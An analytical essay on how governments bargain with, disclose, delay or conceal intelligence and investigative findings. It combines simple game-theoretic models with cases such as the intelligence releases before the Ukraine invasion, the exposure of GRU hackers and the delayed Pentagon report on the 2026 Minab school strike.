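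A leak would destroy the government's leverage. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the finding will come out anyway, silence saves the target only 5 on average, so the most it will give in return falls from 10 to 5. The government still wants at least 2, assuming it gets no credit for a leak, and splitting the gains equally puts the deal at 3.5. Once the chance of a leak exceeds 80 per cent, no deal is acceptable to both sides.

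Evidence about hacking is especially likely to come out, because several organisations often track the same hackers. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) gives the example of a French espionage operation that both Canadian intelligence and the security company Kaspersky were following. A government that offers to stay silent about hackers in exchange for concessions therefore can't promise that others will stay silent too.

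The target also has to believe that the evidence exists. If it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the government has proof, it will make concessions worth at most 3 to avoid a loss of 10. Showing it a genuine photograph might raise its estimate to 80 per cent and that limit to 8, but might also reveal where the camera was.

Showing evidence is riskier for a government that wants to sell it to an ally, because an ally that has seen everything has no reason to pay. *Selling Information* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) studies this problem using the example of an agent who wants a firm to hire her and can prove that she is competent. It shows when she should give away some of the proof at the start and sell the rest "in dribs and drabs".

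Suppose a government says it can prove that a rival sabotaged an ally's undersea cable. The ally would gain 10 from imposing sanctions if the rival did it and lose 10 if it did not. The ally thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the rival did it, so it would give up at most 2.5 for the government's whole evidence file before seeing it.

The government can do better by first showing one document for free. If a government with a false claim could produce that document only one time in three, the ally's estimate rises to 50 per cent, and it will pay 5 for the rest. The government can earn more by selling the rest in two parts, starting with another document that a false claimant could produce one time in three. The ally will pay 3.33 for that document, which raises its estimate to 75 per cent. It could then expect to gain 5 from sanctions without seeing any more, or 7.5 with the full proof,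 so it will pay another 2.5, for a total of 5.83.

Ever smaller instalments would bring the total close to 6.9, but never to the 10 that the proof is worth to an ally if the claim is true. Hörner and Skrzypacz find that the seller can get only part of the value this way, and that a third party can help her get the most possible. For a government, the third party might be an international body that checks the file in confidence and vouches for it.

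A government that threatens to publish evidence can also show the target part of it first. This weakens the government's bargaining position less than showing part of it to an ally who wants the information, because the target is bargaining for silence and still needs it after seeing the evidence.

### The thin record of quiet leverage

*Caught Red-Handed* (Nutt and Pauly 2021) presents a theory of what states do with proof that another state has broken international norms. A state with a lot of power over the wrongdoer tends to conceal the proof. It can then threaten to publish while still letting the wrongdoer back down without losing face, an advantage shared by Kurizaki's private threats. A state with less power is more likely to share the proof with others. If it distrusts the states that have that power, it publishes the proof so that they will look hypocritical if they fail to act.

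Nutt and Pauly test the theory on the nuclear programmes of Taiwan, Libya, South Africa and North Korea. In the summer of 1976, American officials learned that Taiwan was talking to European firms about equipment for reprocessing spent fuel, which can yield plutonium for a bomb. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Taiwan promised to stop all such work after a private protest. In January 1977, American and international inspectors found signs that Taiwan was hiding things at its nuclear research institute, apparently including a secret exit from a reactor's fuel pond.

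Washington demanded that Taiwan redirect its research towards generating power, and Premier Chiang Ching-kuo agreed in April 1977. In 1978, Washington protested again over signs of a secret uranium enrichment programme, and Taiwan gave another assurance, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*. The United States never challenged the programme in international forums, according to The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019).

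Taiwan made concessions while Washington kept its evidence largely private, as the theory predicts. But Taiwan depended on the United States for protection against Beijing, so it had good reason to give way even if Washington had never considered publishing. Washington also had its own reasons to avoid publicly humiliating a partner. The concessions didn't last, and the dispute resumed in January 1988, when the United States smuggled out a Taiwanese scientist who had been passing it information about the programme.

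In October 2003 the United States and its partners intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya but didn't announce the seizure at the time. In December Libya said it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The seizure probably strengthened the American and British position, but Libya had already opened secret talks in March and wanted relief from sanctions, so it might have reached the same agreement anyway.

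There is very little direct evidence that quiet leverage works, partly because successful threats would stay hidden. Suppose governments privately threatened to publish their findings in 100 disputes and 60 of the targets gave way. Neither side would want to talk about those 60 cases. If the governments carried out 30 of the other 40 threats, outsiders would see 30 published findings and no successes, and would conclude that such threats always fail.

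The same secrecy makes it easy to explain any silence as leverage. A silence followed by a concession is not enough to support that explanation. The best evidence would be a document in which officials threaten to publish and another showing that the target gave way because of the threat. Private threats made by telephone or through intelligence services may leave no such records.

### Publishing in order to threaten

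Riemer and Sobelman (2019), in *Coercive Disclosure*, describe how a government may instead publish secret intelligence to show an adversary that it knows about the adversary's plans and may act on them. They are both veterans of Israeli military intelligence, and they call this an "informational threat". They argue that an adversary can easily defy a private message, whereas a public disclosure reaches several audiences at once and is harder to ignore.

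Israel has used the method most often against Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group backed by Iran. In 2010 the Israeli army published a map of the group's positions in one village, and the next year officials gave The Washington Post a map of 950 installations. Some Israelis objected to revealing targets that had been hard to find. In September 2018 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu showed the UN a map of three sites in Beirut where, he said, Hezbollah was converting rockets into precision-guided missiles.

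This need not contradict the bargaining model, in which evidence loses its value as a threat once published, because Israel published only a sample and Hezbollah had to wonder what else it knew. Suppose the group would lose 1 unit by abandoning a workshop and 5 units if an air strike destroyed it. It should abandon any workshop that has more than a 20 per cent chance of being hit. If seeing three workshops correctly identified raises its estimate for the others from 10 to 30 per cent, it should abandon those as well.

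An Israeli intelligence official told Riemer and Sobelman that Hezbollah evacuated the three Beirut sites within days and had to find new ones. This account comes from Israel, which wanted the disclosure to work. The move disrupted Hezbollah's work for a while, but the group continued the project, and Israel had limited success in getting other countries to pressure it.

In Syria, Israel combined disclosure with force. In March 2019 it released the "Golan File", which contained photographs, maps and the names of men it accused of building a Hezbollah network near the Israeli border. Israel did this partly to embarrass Russia, which had promised to keep Iran and Hezbollah 50 to 60 miles away. Israel was also bombing targets in Syria, so any retreat by the group might have been due more to the bombing than to the file.

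In a later article, Riemer and Sobelman add the campaign that Turkey began after Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul in 2018. They say that Turkey used intelligence to pressure both Saudi Arabia and the United States. It shared a transcript of the killing with other intelligence services, and CNN published parts of it that December, but Turkey still hadn't released the recording when Riemer and Sobelman's article appeared. Turkey therefore combined both approaches, revealing that it had the evidence but withholding the most damaging part.

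Riemer and Sobelman conclude that disclosure is often not enough by itself and can fail against an opponent that is determined or doesn't mind public pressure. In *First an Inch, then a Mile*, Riemer (2022) warns that disclosure can also weaken deterrence, cause escalation or expose the government to ridicule.

### The releases before the invasion of Ukraine

The United States first tried to prevent the Russian invasion of Ukraine privately. In early November 2021, President Biden sent CIA director William Burns to Moscow to warn Russian leaders of the consequences of invading. When the build-up of troops continued, American officials began to describe Russia's plans in public. On 3 February 2022, they said that Russia was preparing a fake video of a Ukrainian attack to use as a pretext. Britain had already named a Ukrainian politician whom it said Russia was considering to lead a puppet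 government.

In *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War*, Dylan and Maguire (2022) see these releases as part of a campaign that began in January 2017, when American agencies publicly blamed Russia for interfering in the 2016 presidential election. In 2014, Western governments exposed fairly little about Russia's unacknowledged operations in Crimea and eastern Ukraine. *Public intelligence as a strategic tool* describes the Ukraine disclosures as a means of deterring Russia, countering its version of events and applying diplomatic pressure.

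Washington's disclosures didn't deter Russia, which invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. If, for example, Moscow expected to gain 20 from the invasion and lose 5 from being exposed beforehand, exposure would not have stopped it. Washington had already published its findings, so it was not offering to keep quiet if Russia withdrew. It could only threaten other measures, such as sanctions and weapons for Ukraine.

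The releases may have made it harder for Russia to blame Ukraine. Russia never put out the video American officials had described. Exposure may have ruined the plan, but Moscow may also have dropped it for other reasons or never settled on it. Washington didn't publish its evidence, and reporters who remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons pressed officials for proof.

The warnings also gave allies several weeks to prepare sanctions, which they imposed within days of the invasion. This is probably the best argument for the releases. However, private briefings could have started the same preparations, and an invasion on that scale might have united the allies without any warning.

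### Naming hackers

When a government catches another state's hackers, it can complain privately first and go public if the hacking continues. Egloff and Smeets point out that going public at that stage signals that the government is willing to escalate. In May 2014, the US Justice Department unsealed charges against five Chinese military hackers while the two countries were preparing for a presidential summit. Egloff and Smeets say the charges gave Washington leverage, sped up talks on cybersecurity and made the subject a priority for both presidents.

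The Netherlands waited longer to publish its evidence. On 13 April 2018, Dutch officers caught four members of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, in a car full of hacking equipment parked near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The government expelled them and kept the story secret until 4 October, when it published their passports and a receipt for their taxi to the airport in Moscow.

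That left almost six months for bargaining, but no offer to Moscow has become public. The Dutch were also coordinating the announcement with other governments, which takes time. They risked little by publishing, because they had caught the men in person. Egloff and Smeets think publishing would have been much harder if the Dutch had learned of the operation by breaking into the GRU's computers.

Egloff and Smeets also cite a study of nine hacking groups by Columbia University researchers, which found that if the disclosures about these groups were meant to deter similar behaviour, they "unequivocally failed". The groups did pause their operations, so exposure at least delayed them. That fits what happened to Hezbollah's workshops in Beirut.

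### When better attribution weakens deterrence

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, show that a government can deter fewer attacks as it gets better at identifying attackers.

In one of their examples, North Korea gains 1/3 from a cyberattack and loses 1 if the United States retaliates. The United States retaliates only if it is at least 50 per cent sure that North Korea attacked. It sees suspicious traffic from North Korean servers after three-quarters of attacks, but also a quarter of the time when there was no attack. In equilibrium, North Korea takes 25 per cent of its opportunities to attack. If it attacked more often, the United States would always retaliate after suspicious traffic, and attacking wouldn't be worthwhile. If it attacked less often, the United States would never be sure enough to retaliate.

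American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and they can find it in a quarter of attacks. The United States is certain to retaliate when they find it, but a one-in-four chance of losing 1 isn't enough to deter an attack worth 1/3. Suspicious traffic without the code is now weaker evidence of an attack, because the analysts might have found the code if the attack had been real. The United States therefore becomes less willing to retaliate after such traffic, and North Korea attacks more often, at 33 per cent of its opportunities.

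In another example, Israel and Saudi Arabia are potential attackers and Iran is the defender. Iran must be more than 75 per cent sure who attacked before it retaliates. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks. Israel attacks at 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 per cent. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. It can no longer be sure enough to retaliate for an attack that looks Saudi, so Saudi Arabia attacks more. Because some Saudi attacks look Israeli, Iran also becomes less sure who is behind attacks that look Israeli. In the end Iran never retaliates, and Israel and Saudi Arabia both attack whenever they can.

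Attackers can hide behind one another. According to American officials, the GRU used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. A government that always blames the same countries makes this easier. Wolitzky told MIT News that automatic retaliation against Russia and China would let North Korea and Iran attack with impunity.

In the model, some improvements in attribution always help, such as reducing false alarms or detecting more attacks without making the culprits harder to identify. Others can do harm, but only because attackers know about them. A government that improved its attribution secretly could only gain, so it has a reason to withhold a finding that would reveal a new ability. Baliga and colleagues doubt that attackers would stay completely unaware of such improvements. They add that the same effects would arise if attackers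 had only an imperfect idea of what the government could detect.

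## When to publish: delay and timing

A government that would rather not publish a finding today may be willing to publish it next year. By then an election will have passed, the minister responsible may have retired, and most reporters will have moved on to other stories. But people grow more suspicious the longer a finding stays secret.

### Waiting for the cost to fall

Suppose publishing a damaging finding would do a government 10 units of harm now but only 6 after the next election, and suspicion does it 0.5 units of harm for each month of silence. Waiting is then better if the election is less than eight months away. If the election is six months away, waiting does 9 units of harm, 3 from suspicion and 6 from publication, so the government waits. If the election is a year away, waiting does 12 units of harm, so the government does better to publish at once.

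Findings completed early in a term should therefore come out promptly, while those completed in the last eight months should stay secret until after the election. The suspicion a government has already faced doesn't affect this choice, because publishing won't undo it. So a delay that starts innocently, because an inquiry overruns, can become deliberate as the election approaches.

The political damage from publishing can also shrink gradually as the public loses interest. If the damage starts at 10 and falls by 10 per cent a month, waiting for the first month reduces it by 1 and waiting for the second reduces it by a further 0.9. Waiting for the eighth month would reduce it by only 0.48, less than the harm done by another month of suspicion, so the government publishes after seven months. Governments that wait for interest to fade release findings on dates that depend on when each inquiry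 ended, while those that wait for elections to pass release few damaging findings in the months before a vote and many after it.

Suspicion grows the longer a government stays silent, because its inquiry is less likely to be still running. Imagine that half of all findings would damage the government, which hides those and publishes the rest as soon as each inquiry ends. If 90 per cent of inquiries take longer than a month, a month of silence raises the chance that the finding is damaging from 50 per cent to only 53. If 30 per cent take longer than eight months, the chance is 77 per cent by then, and if 5 per cent take longer than two years, it reaches 95 per cent by that point. Suspicion therefore grows fastest in the months when most inquiries finish, so a constant 0.5 a month is a simplification.

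### Waiting for other people's news

Outside news can make waiting worthwhile even if the cost of publishing never changes. Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, study a sender who knows that public news about the same question is coming. As Kolb and Zhou (2026) explain in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, a sender who waits keeps the option of never disclosing, which is valuable if the news is very favourable.

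In the earlier case, outsiders think there is an even chance that a finding exists, and their estimate after silence is 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. A government with a finding of 0.45 would publish if it cared only about this month. But a foreign inquiry will report next month, and its report is equally likely to raise the estimate for a silent government to 0.62 or lower it to 0.20. Publishing now gives the government 0.45 in both months, or 0.90 in total. If it waits, it gets 0.41 this month. Next month it can stay silent if the estimate rises and get 0.62, or publish if the estimate falls and get 0.45, for an average of 0.535. The government therefore waits, because its expected total is 0.945 rather than 0.90.

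Under these assumptions, only governments with findings above 0.48 publish immediately. (The estimate after silence would actually be slightly higher than 0.41, because the hidden findings now include some better ones.) Governments with findings just below 0.48 publish if the outside news is bad and stay silent if it is good. Official disclosures should therefore cluster after damaging news from elsewhere. The Soviet Union made its admission about flight 007 after such news.

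Delay can also make a disclosure look better. In *Not Only What but Also When*, Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2014) study a sender who may obtain several pieces of evidence over two periods. In their model, outsiders read a late disclosure more favourably than an early one, because a sender who already has all the evidence has less reason to wait.

For example, suppose 100 governments have middling evidence about how quickly rescuers reached a sinking ship. Fifty of them also have damning evidence about why it sank. They hide the damning evidence and publish the rescue evidence at once, since they expect nothing better. Of the 50 that don't yet know the cause, 25 also publish the rescue evidence at once. The other 25 wait, because if the cause turns out to reflect well on them, they can publish that and leave out the rescue.

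Two in five of the governments that didn't know the cause later learn it. Half of those get good news and publish it, and the other half get bad news and hide it. Of the 70 governments that published the rescue evidence early and nothing since, 55 (79 per cent) are hiding something damning. Of the 20 that published it late and by itself, 5 (25 per cent) are. Publishing late doesn't help a government when everyone knows that its inquiry is complete, because nobody will think it was waiting for more evidence.

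### Publishing just before a deadline

Elections also affect when governments publish findings that clear them. In *When to Drop a Bombshell* (2018), Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin study a sender who wants to look good at a fixed deadline, such as an election. Publishing early shows confidence but gives critics more time to find mistakes.

Suppose half of all reports that clear a government are sound and half are flawed, and critics have a 10 per cent chance each week of exposing a flawed one. Half the reports of each kind are ready ten weeks before an election, and the rest one week before. A government with a sound report publishes it as soon as it is ready. A flawed report has a 35 per cent chance of going unexposed through ten weeks of scrutiny and a 90 per cent chance through one week.

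If no government published a flawed report early, voters would trust early reports completely, and some governments would then risk publishing flawed ones early. In equilibrium, governments publish early about one in eight of the flawed reports that are ready early, and hold the rest until the last week before the vote. Voters put the chance that a report is sound at 96 per cent if it has survived ten weeks of scrutiny, but at only 37 per cent if it appeared a week before the vote and nobody has yet found a mistake.

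Gratton and colleagues found support for their predictions in data on US presidential scandals and initial public offerings. The president's opponents often release the scandals, so these data are only indirect evidence about how governments time their own reports.

### Dates that outsiders can check

Some findings concern things that change, such as whether an air force's target lists are accurate. Kolb and Zhou study a sender who obtains one piece of evidence about a changing situation at some point and can publish it any time after that. They compare cases where the evidence has a verifiable date with cases where it does not.

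Suppose accurate lists become inaccurate, and officials correct inaccurate ones, at the same rate of 0.1 a month. With no other information, the public puts the chance that the lists are accurate at 50 per cent. If an audit found them inaccurate *a* months ago, the chance that they are accurate now is

0.5 × (1 − *e*^(−0.2*a*))

If the government publishes an audit that found a failure in the lists, the public's estimate of the chance that the current lists are sound depends on the audit's age. The estimate is zero on the day of the audit, 23 per cent after three months, 35 per cent after six and 45 per cent after a year. If the estimate after silence is 35 per cent, the government should hold the audit for six months. It can then publish without lowering the public's opinion of the current lists, because the audit's date shows that the failure is old.

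When evidence has a verifiable date, Kolb and Zhou show that the sender publishes good news immediately and bad news only after a delay of this kind. Without dates, even good news may be delayed. In the example, a clean audit from six months ago would justify an estimate of only 65 per cent, but if it is undated, a government could hope to pass it off as new. If the public's initial opinion is high enough and the government is patient enough, the government will sometimes hold back good evidence. Undated bad evidence may come out in bursts after long delays, or never. Requiring dates can therefore help the public get both kinds of news sooner.

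The cause of a sinking doesn't change, so this argument applies only to what a finding implies about the present. A ministry can say it has corrected an old failure, and the report's date supports that claim. But the date can also embarrass the ministry by showing how long it held the report, as with the Army's report on the Washington collision.

Outsiders can learn more from a delay if they know when officials could have ended it. Buhai (2025), in *Reputation and Disclosure in Dynamic Networks*, models a sealed file whose existence, holder and review dates are public. At each review the holder can keep the file or release it, and if the holder keeps it, outsiders can rule out any findings the holder would have released.

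In the five-grade example, suppose a minister would release a 4 or a 5 at the first review. If the minister withholds the file, the public's estimate falls from 3 to 2, the average of the remaining grades. The public then learns nothing more from silence until the next review. If the review dates are secret and the public thinks there is an even chance that the first review has happened, its estimate falls only to 2.6. A government that never announces a timetable therefore attracts less suspicion than one that announces review dates and lets them pass without publishing.

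Buhai also considers two offices that hold certified copies of the same file. When one office decides at a review not to publish its copy, outsiders can rule out some findings before the other office decides anything. If a parliamentary committee received a report and chose not to publish it, that choice would also affect how people interpret the ministry's silence.

### Days when nobody is watching

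Governments can also publish on a day when other news will get most of the attention. The best evidence that they time their actions this way concerns military operations. Durante and Zhuravskaya (2018), in *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, compared the dates of Israeli attacks on Palestinians between 2000 and 2011 with American television news. Attacks were more likely just before days when important, predictable events dominated the news.

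The pattern held for attacks that risked killing civilians and that Israel could easily postpone. Durante and Zhuravskaya found no similar pattern in Palestinian attacks. They also found that broadcast coverage was especially emotional on the day after an attack, which gave Israel a reason to want other news to dominate that day.

These are averages over many attacks, so they can't show that anyone chose a particular date for its publicity. They also concern attacks rather than reports. But postponing a report is usually easier than postponing a raid, so a government willing to time a raid this way would probably do the same with a report.

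### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab during classes. The school was next to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Iranian officials say the strike killed more than 175 children and teachers, Reuters reported (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Minab prosecutor's final count is 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, recorded at least 157.

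The first American finding on the strike on a school in Iran leaked within a week of the attack. On 5 March, two US officials told Reuters that military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible but had not finished their work (Arab News, *US investigation points to likely US responsibility in Iran school strike*, 2026). The officials did not rule out that new evidence could clear the United States (The Times of Israel, *US probe said to indicate American forces likely launched strike*). On 11 March, The New York Times reported that the investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible. The reported findings traced the strike to outdated targeting data (Human Rights Watch, *Iran*, 2026).

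A White House spokeswoman replied that "this investigation is ongoing", according to Michigan Public (2026). Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a general would lead the inquiry and take "as long as necessary". He promised the military would find the truth and "share it when we have it", according to FOX 5 DC's *Iran girls school bombing*. President Trump had at first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't certain who was responsible, and finally said he would accept the Pentagon's results.

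The general, who came from outside Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters running the war, submitted findings to it in April, according to CNN's sources as cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Regan writes that lawmakers described the submission as an initial version, which CENTCOM had held ever since. On 19 May CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). He said the case was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base.

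In June Trump told reporters that "mistakes are made; war is nasty" and that a report might come out as early as that Thursday, according to Reader Supported News' *Pentagon*, a copy of an NBC News story. No report appeared, and on 24 June he said of the missile, "I don't think it was us." Senators meanwhile drafted a defence bill that would restrict three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until he handed over the investigation and other material, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike* (2026).

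On 13 July more than two dozen Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth and Cooper. The letter, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), gave them until 20 July to finalise the investigation, give Congress the complete text and provide an unclassified version for public release. The senators also wanted a plan to prevent a similar strike. A Pentagon official told Reuters that the investigation was ongoing, with no updates to announce.

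More of the finding leaked in September. The unreleased review blamed old intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on an AI system made by Palantir, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). The same month, a UN fact-finding mission said there were "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab. The State Department said it didn't consider the UN report credible. In a letter dated 8 October and published by Representative Crow's office (2026), House members complained that the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released its findings.

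A week later, on 15 October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report at least until after the midterm elections on 3 November. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), the report had been almost finished for months. Crust News is openly hostile to the Trump administration, but it attributes these details to Bloomberg.

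The Republicans lost ground in the midterms. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Trump and Vice President JD Vance have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to the defeats. By 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote, the Pentagon still hadn't published its findings.

### Election or review?

Bloomberg's report of an instruction not to release the findings before polling day is the best evidence that the election mattered. A legal or intelligence review ends when the reviewers finish, so it gives officials no reason to choose that date. Suppose an observer initially thinks electoral timing and a slow review are equally likely explanations, and that the instruction is 20 times as likely under the first. If the instruction was real, the probability of electoral timing rises to 95 per cent. If the observer thinks there is only an 80 per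 cent chance that Bloomberg's account is right, and would otherwise return to even odds, the probability is 86 per cent.

The dates also fit the simple rule. The general submitted the findings about seven months before the election, and in the example a government does better to wait when the election is no more than eight months away. But the numbers in the example are invented, and almost any finding completed that spring would have fit the rule.

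Officials gave CNN other reasons for the delay. One said that CENTCOM needed to look further into the causes of the targeting error because the mistakes went back years. This is plausible for a database error and could explain several months of work after April, but not why the work should last until after the election or why staff would already regard the report as nearly finished.

Waiting for intelligence analysts is a weaker explanation for the delay. Analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), normally review all the available information after an important strike. CNN's sources said that nobody had ordered this review by early July. One source said the review couldn't run at the same time as the general's inquiry, but CENTCOM had held the general's findings since April. If the Pentagon needed the analysts' review before it could publish, it had a strong reason to order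 it sooner.

Legal review or classification might have held up the public version, since officials were already considering in June whether to classify the results. But the senators had asked for an unclassified version, and the Pentagon answered in July that the investigation was ongoing, without mentioning any secrets that lawyers had to remove. Officials could also have accepted responsibility in a single sentence without waiting for a full declassified report. According to Airwars, by June they had gone no further than saying that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a Guard base.

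CENTCOM's civilian harm team has shrunk from ten people to one, and officials told The Intercept (2026) that it still hadn't finished its cases from Yemen. A staff shortage like this could delay hundreds of ordinary cases. It is a less convincing explanation for the delay over Minab, because a general from outside CENTCOM conducted that inquiry, and Cooper told senators in May that it was the only active civilian casualty investigation of the war.

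American officials also sometimes avoid sensitive announcements shortly before an election so that they don't seem to be influencing it. That custom could explain why the Pentagon published nothing in September and October, but not why it had published nothing by August. Officials who were following the custom could have said so publicly, instead of repeating that the investigation was ongoing.

Another motive, unrelated to the election, is reluctance to contradict the president. CNN's source said the Pentagon wanted to avoid repeating what happened in June 2025, when a DIA assessment undercut Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The agency's director later lost his job. Trump said on 24 June that he didn't think the missile was American, so an official finding that it was would have contradicted him again. The finding may also have embarrassed Hegseth,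 because he had scaled back the Pentagon office for preventing civilian casualties and the review reportedly listed staffing cuts among the causes.

The UN mission's statement gives some support to these other motives. In the model of Acharya and colleagues, a government should be more willing to publish a middling finding when worse news comes from outside. The UN mission said that the failure to update the targeting database "went beyond mere negligence". A Pentagon report describing an honest mistake should have looked better than that, even with unflattering details. The Pentagon may have withheld it because the election was weeks away, or because the details would have hurt Hegseth more than the UN's accusation did.

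Much of the damage to the administration's reputation had already happened. Voters could read the preliminary finding in March and more of the reported conclusions in September, so withholding the report hid little from anyone who followed the story. An official report would have brought hearings and another round of coverage in the last weeks of a campaign. It would also have made it much harder for the president to keep saying that the missile might not have been American. The Pentagon therefore probably worried more about the attention publication would bring than about what people would learn from it.

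The motives lead to different predictions for the months after the election. If officials were waiting only for the vote, they should release the report fairly soon, since suspicion keeps growing and their main reason for delay is gone. If they are protecting the president or Hegseth, they should stay silent until one of the two leaves office or Congress obtains the report. Three weeks is too short to tell which motive applies, because preparing a public version takes time. The lawmakers who demanded the report may have more power to get it when the new Congress begins in January, and the Pentagon might prefer to publish first.

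## Exposure and the loss of credibility

Reporters learned much of what the Pentagon's review of the Minab strike had found while the report was still secret. Any government that withholds a finding risks its exposure through a leak, a court, another government or an archive. People then learn both the finding and that officials hid it, and they may be slower to believe the same government next time.

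Call the gain from hiding a finding *H*, the chance of exposure *e*, and the value of the credibility the government would lose *C*. Hiding pays when

*H* > *e* × *C*

Suppose being believed is worth 1 a year to a government, and a benefit next year counts for 0.9 of the same benefit now. If exposure would destroy its credibility for good, starting next year, the loss *C* is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, or 9. With a 10 per cent chance of exposure, the expected loss is 0.9, so hiding the finding is worthwhile only if the government gains more than that from it.

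The leader who makes the decision needs credibility only while in office, so a short term reduces *C* for the leader but not for the state.

| Years left in office | Leader's loss from exposure | Gain that makes hiding worthwhile at *e* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 3.10 | 0.31 |
| No limit (the state) | 9.00 | 0.90 |

A leader with two years left will hide a finding for a gain of 0.2, even though the state's expected loss is 0.9. Loyalty to a party or concern for a place in history would narrow this gap between the leader's interests and the state's, but slow exposure widens it. A secret with a 10 per cent chance of coming out each year has a 34 per cent chance of coming out within four years and a 65 per cent chance within ten, and a leader who will be gone in four years can ignore the added risk after that.

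*C* also depends on what officials said while they were hiding the finding. Suppose the government gains 0.4 from silence and would lose 3 if exposed, while it gains 1 from a false denial and would lose 9. Denial is best if the chance of exposure is below 10 per cent, silence is best between 10 and 13 per cent, and above that the government should publish. Moscow's denial that it had the recorders from flight 007 fits the range below 10 per cent, since it thought nobody else knew it had them.

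### How governments earn and spend credibility

Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studies someone who repeatedly relies on an informant who may be a friend or an enemy. A friend tells the truth. An enemy also tells the truth at first to build trust, then lies once enough is at stake. After that lie comes out, nobody believes the enemy again.

A government that cares only about its own advantage would behave like the enemy in Sobel's model. Suppose it could gain 1 by misleading people about a minor collision this year, and expects to gain 5 by misleading them about something serious next year. It would tell the truth about the collision to preserve next year's gain, which is worth 4.5 today. If it expected to gain only 1 next year, worth 0.9 today, it would lie about the collision.

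A good record on small matters is weak evidence of honesty about a large one. Suppose outsiders think a government is equally likely to be honest or opportunistic. If opportunists always tell the truth about minor incidents, one more accurate report leaves the estimated probability that the government is honest at 50 per cent. If they lie about 40 per cent of minor incidents, an accurate report raises it to 63 per cent.

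Anne Sartori applied similar reasoning to threats between states in *The Might of the Pen* (2002). When a state is caught bluffing, others are less likely to believe it in later disputes. Leaders therefore have a reason to be honest, even if that means conceding a dispute they care little about, so that others will believe them in disputes that matter more to them. Sartori argues that this is why diplomacy can work even though statements are easy to make.

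For the same reason, a government can have a motive to admit fault. Suppose it would gain 2 by falsely denying that its troops started a border clash. If the lie were exposed, nobody would believe its denials for the next five years. If being believed is worth 1 a year, discounted as before, it would lose 3.7. The government should therefore admit fault if the chance of exposure is above 54 per cent. Below that, it lies, and if the lie is never exposed, it keeps a reputation for honesty that it doesn't deserve.

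### Three kinds of lost trust

People may stop believing a government's denials after one is exposed as a lie. Suppose they initially think there is an even chance that the government was behind an incident. They also think that an innocent government would always deny involvement and that a guilty one would do so 20 per cent of the time. A denial then lowers their estimate of its guilt from 50 to 17 per cent. If an exposed lie persuades them that a guilty government would deny involvement 80 per cent of the time, a denial in a similar incident lowers the estimate only to 44 per cent, so even an innocent government can do little to clear its name by denying involvement.

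Exposure can also weaken true accusations. Suppose an ally will impose sanctions only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that a rival cut a cable, and it starts at 50 per cent. If the ally thinks the accusing government would always report a real attack and would invent an attack in 10 per cent of cases where there was none, an accusation raises its estimate to 91 per cent. If exposure leads the ally to raise that 10 per cent to 50 per cent, the same accusation raises its estimate to only 67 per cent, and it does not impose sanctions.

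The third possible loss is other governments' willingness to share evidence, but hiding a finding from the public may instead make a government a more attractive partner, because those who supply secret material usually want it kept secret. Suppliers worry about leaks and misuse. After the Manchester Arena bombing in May 2017, The New York Times published photographs of bomb fragments from the investigation, and British police stopped sharing information about the attack with the United States. They resumed about a day later, after receiving assurances. The break was probably so short partly because Britain depended heavily on American intelligence.

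### When somebody else has the evidence

Each additional holder of the evidence raises *e*, the chance of exposure. If three governments hold a recording and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of releasing it, the chance that it comes out is 27 per cent. At that probability, the gain needed to justify concealment in the first example rises from 0.9 to 2.4.

Iran faced this problem after its air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing 176 people. Iranian officials blamed a technical fault. The next day Canada's prime minister said that intelligence pointed to an Iranian missile, and news organisations published video that seemed to show the strike. Iran admitted on 11 January that it had shot down the plane. Some officials may not have known the truth at first, but a Revolutionary Guard commander said he had told his superiors on the day of the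 crash that a missile might have hit the plane.

Someone with the same evidence can also publish a rival interpretation. American and Indonesian investigators reached opposing conclusions about the 1997 SilkAir crash, which killed 104 people, according to Fliegerfaust's *China Eastern MU5735*. The NTSB (2022) took what it called the "unusual step" of publishing its own comments in December 2022, after Ethiopia left them out of its final report on the 2019 crash of a Boeing 737 Max.

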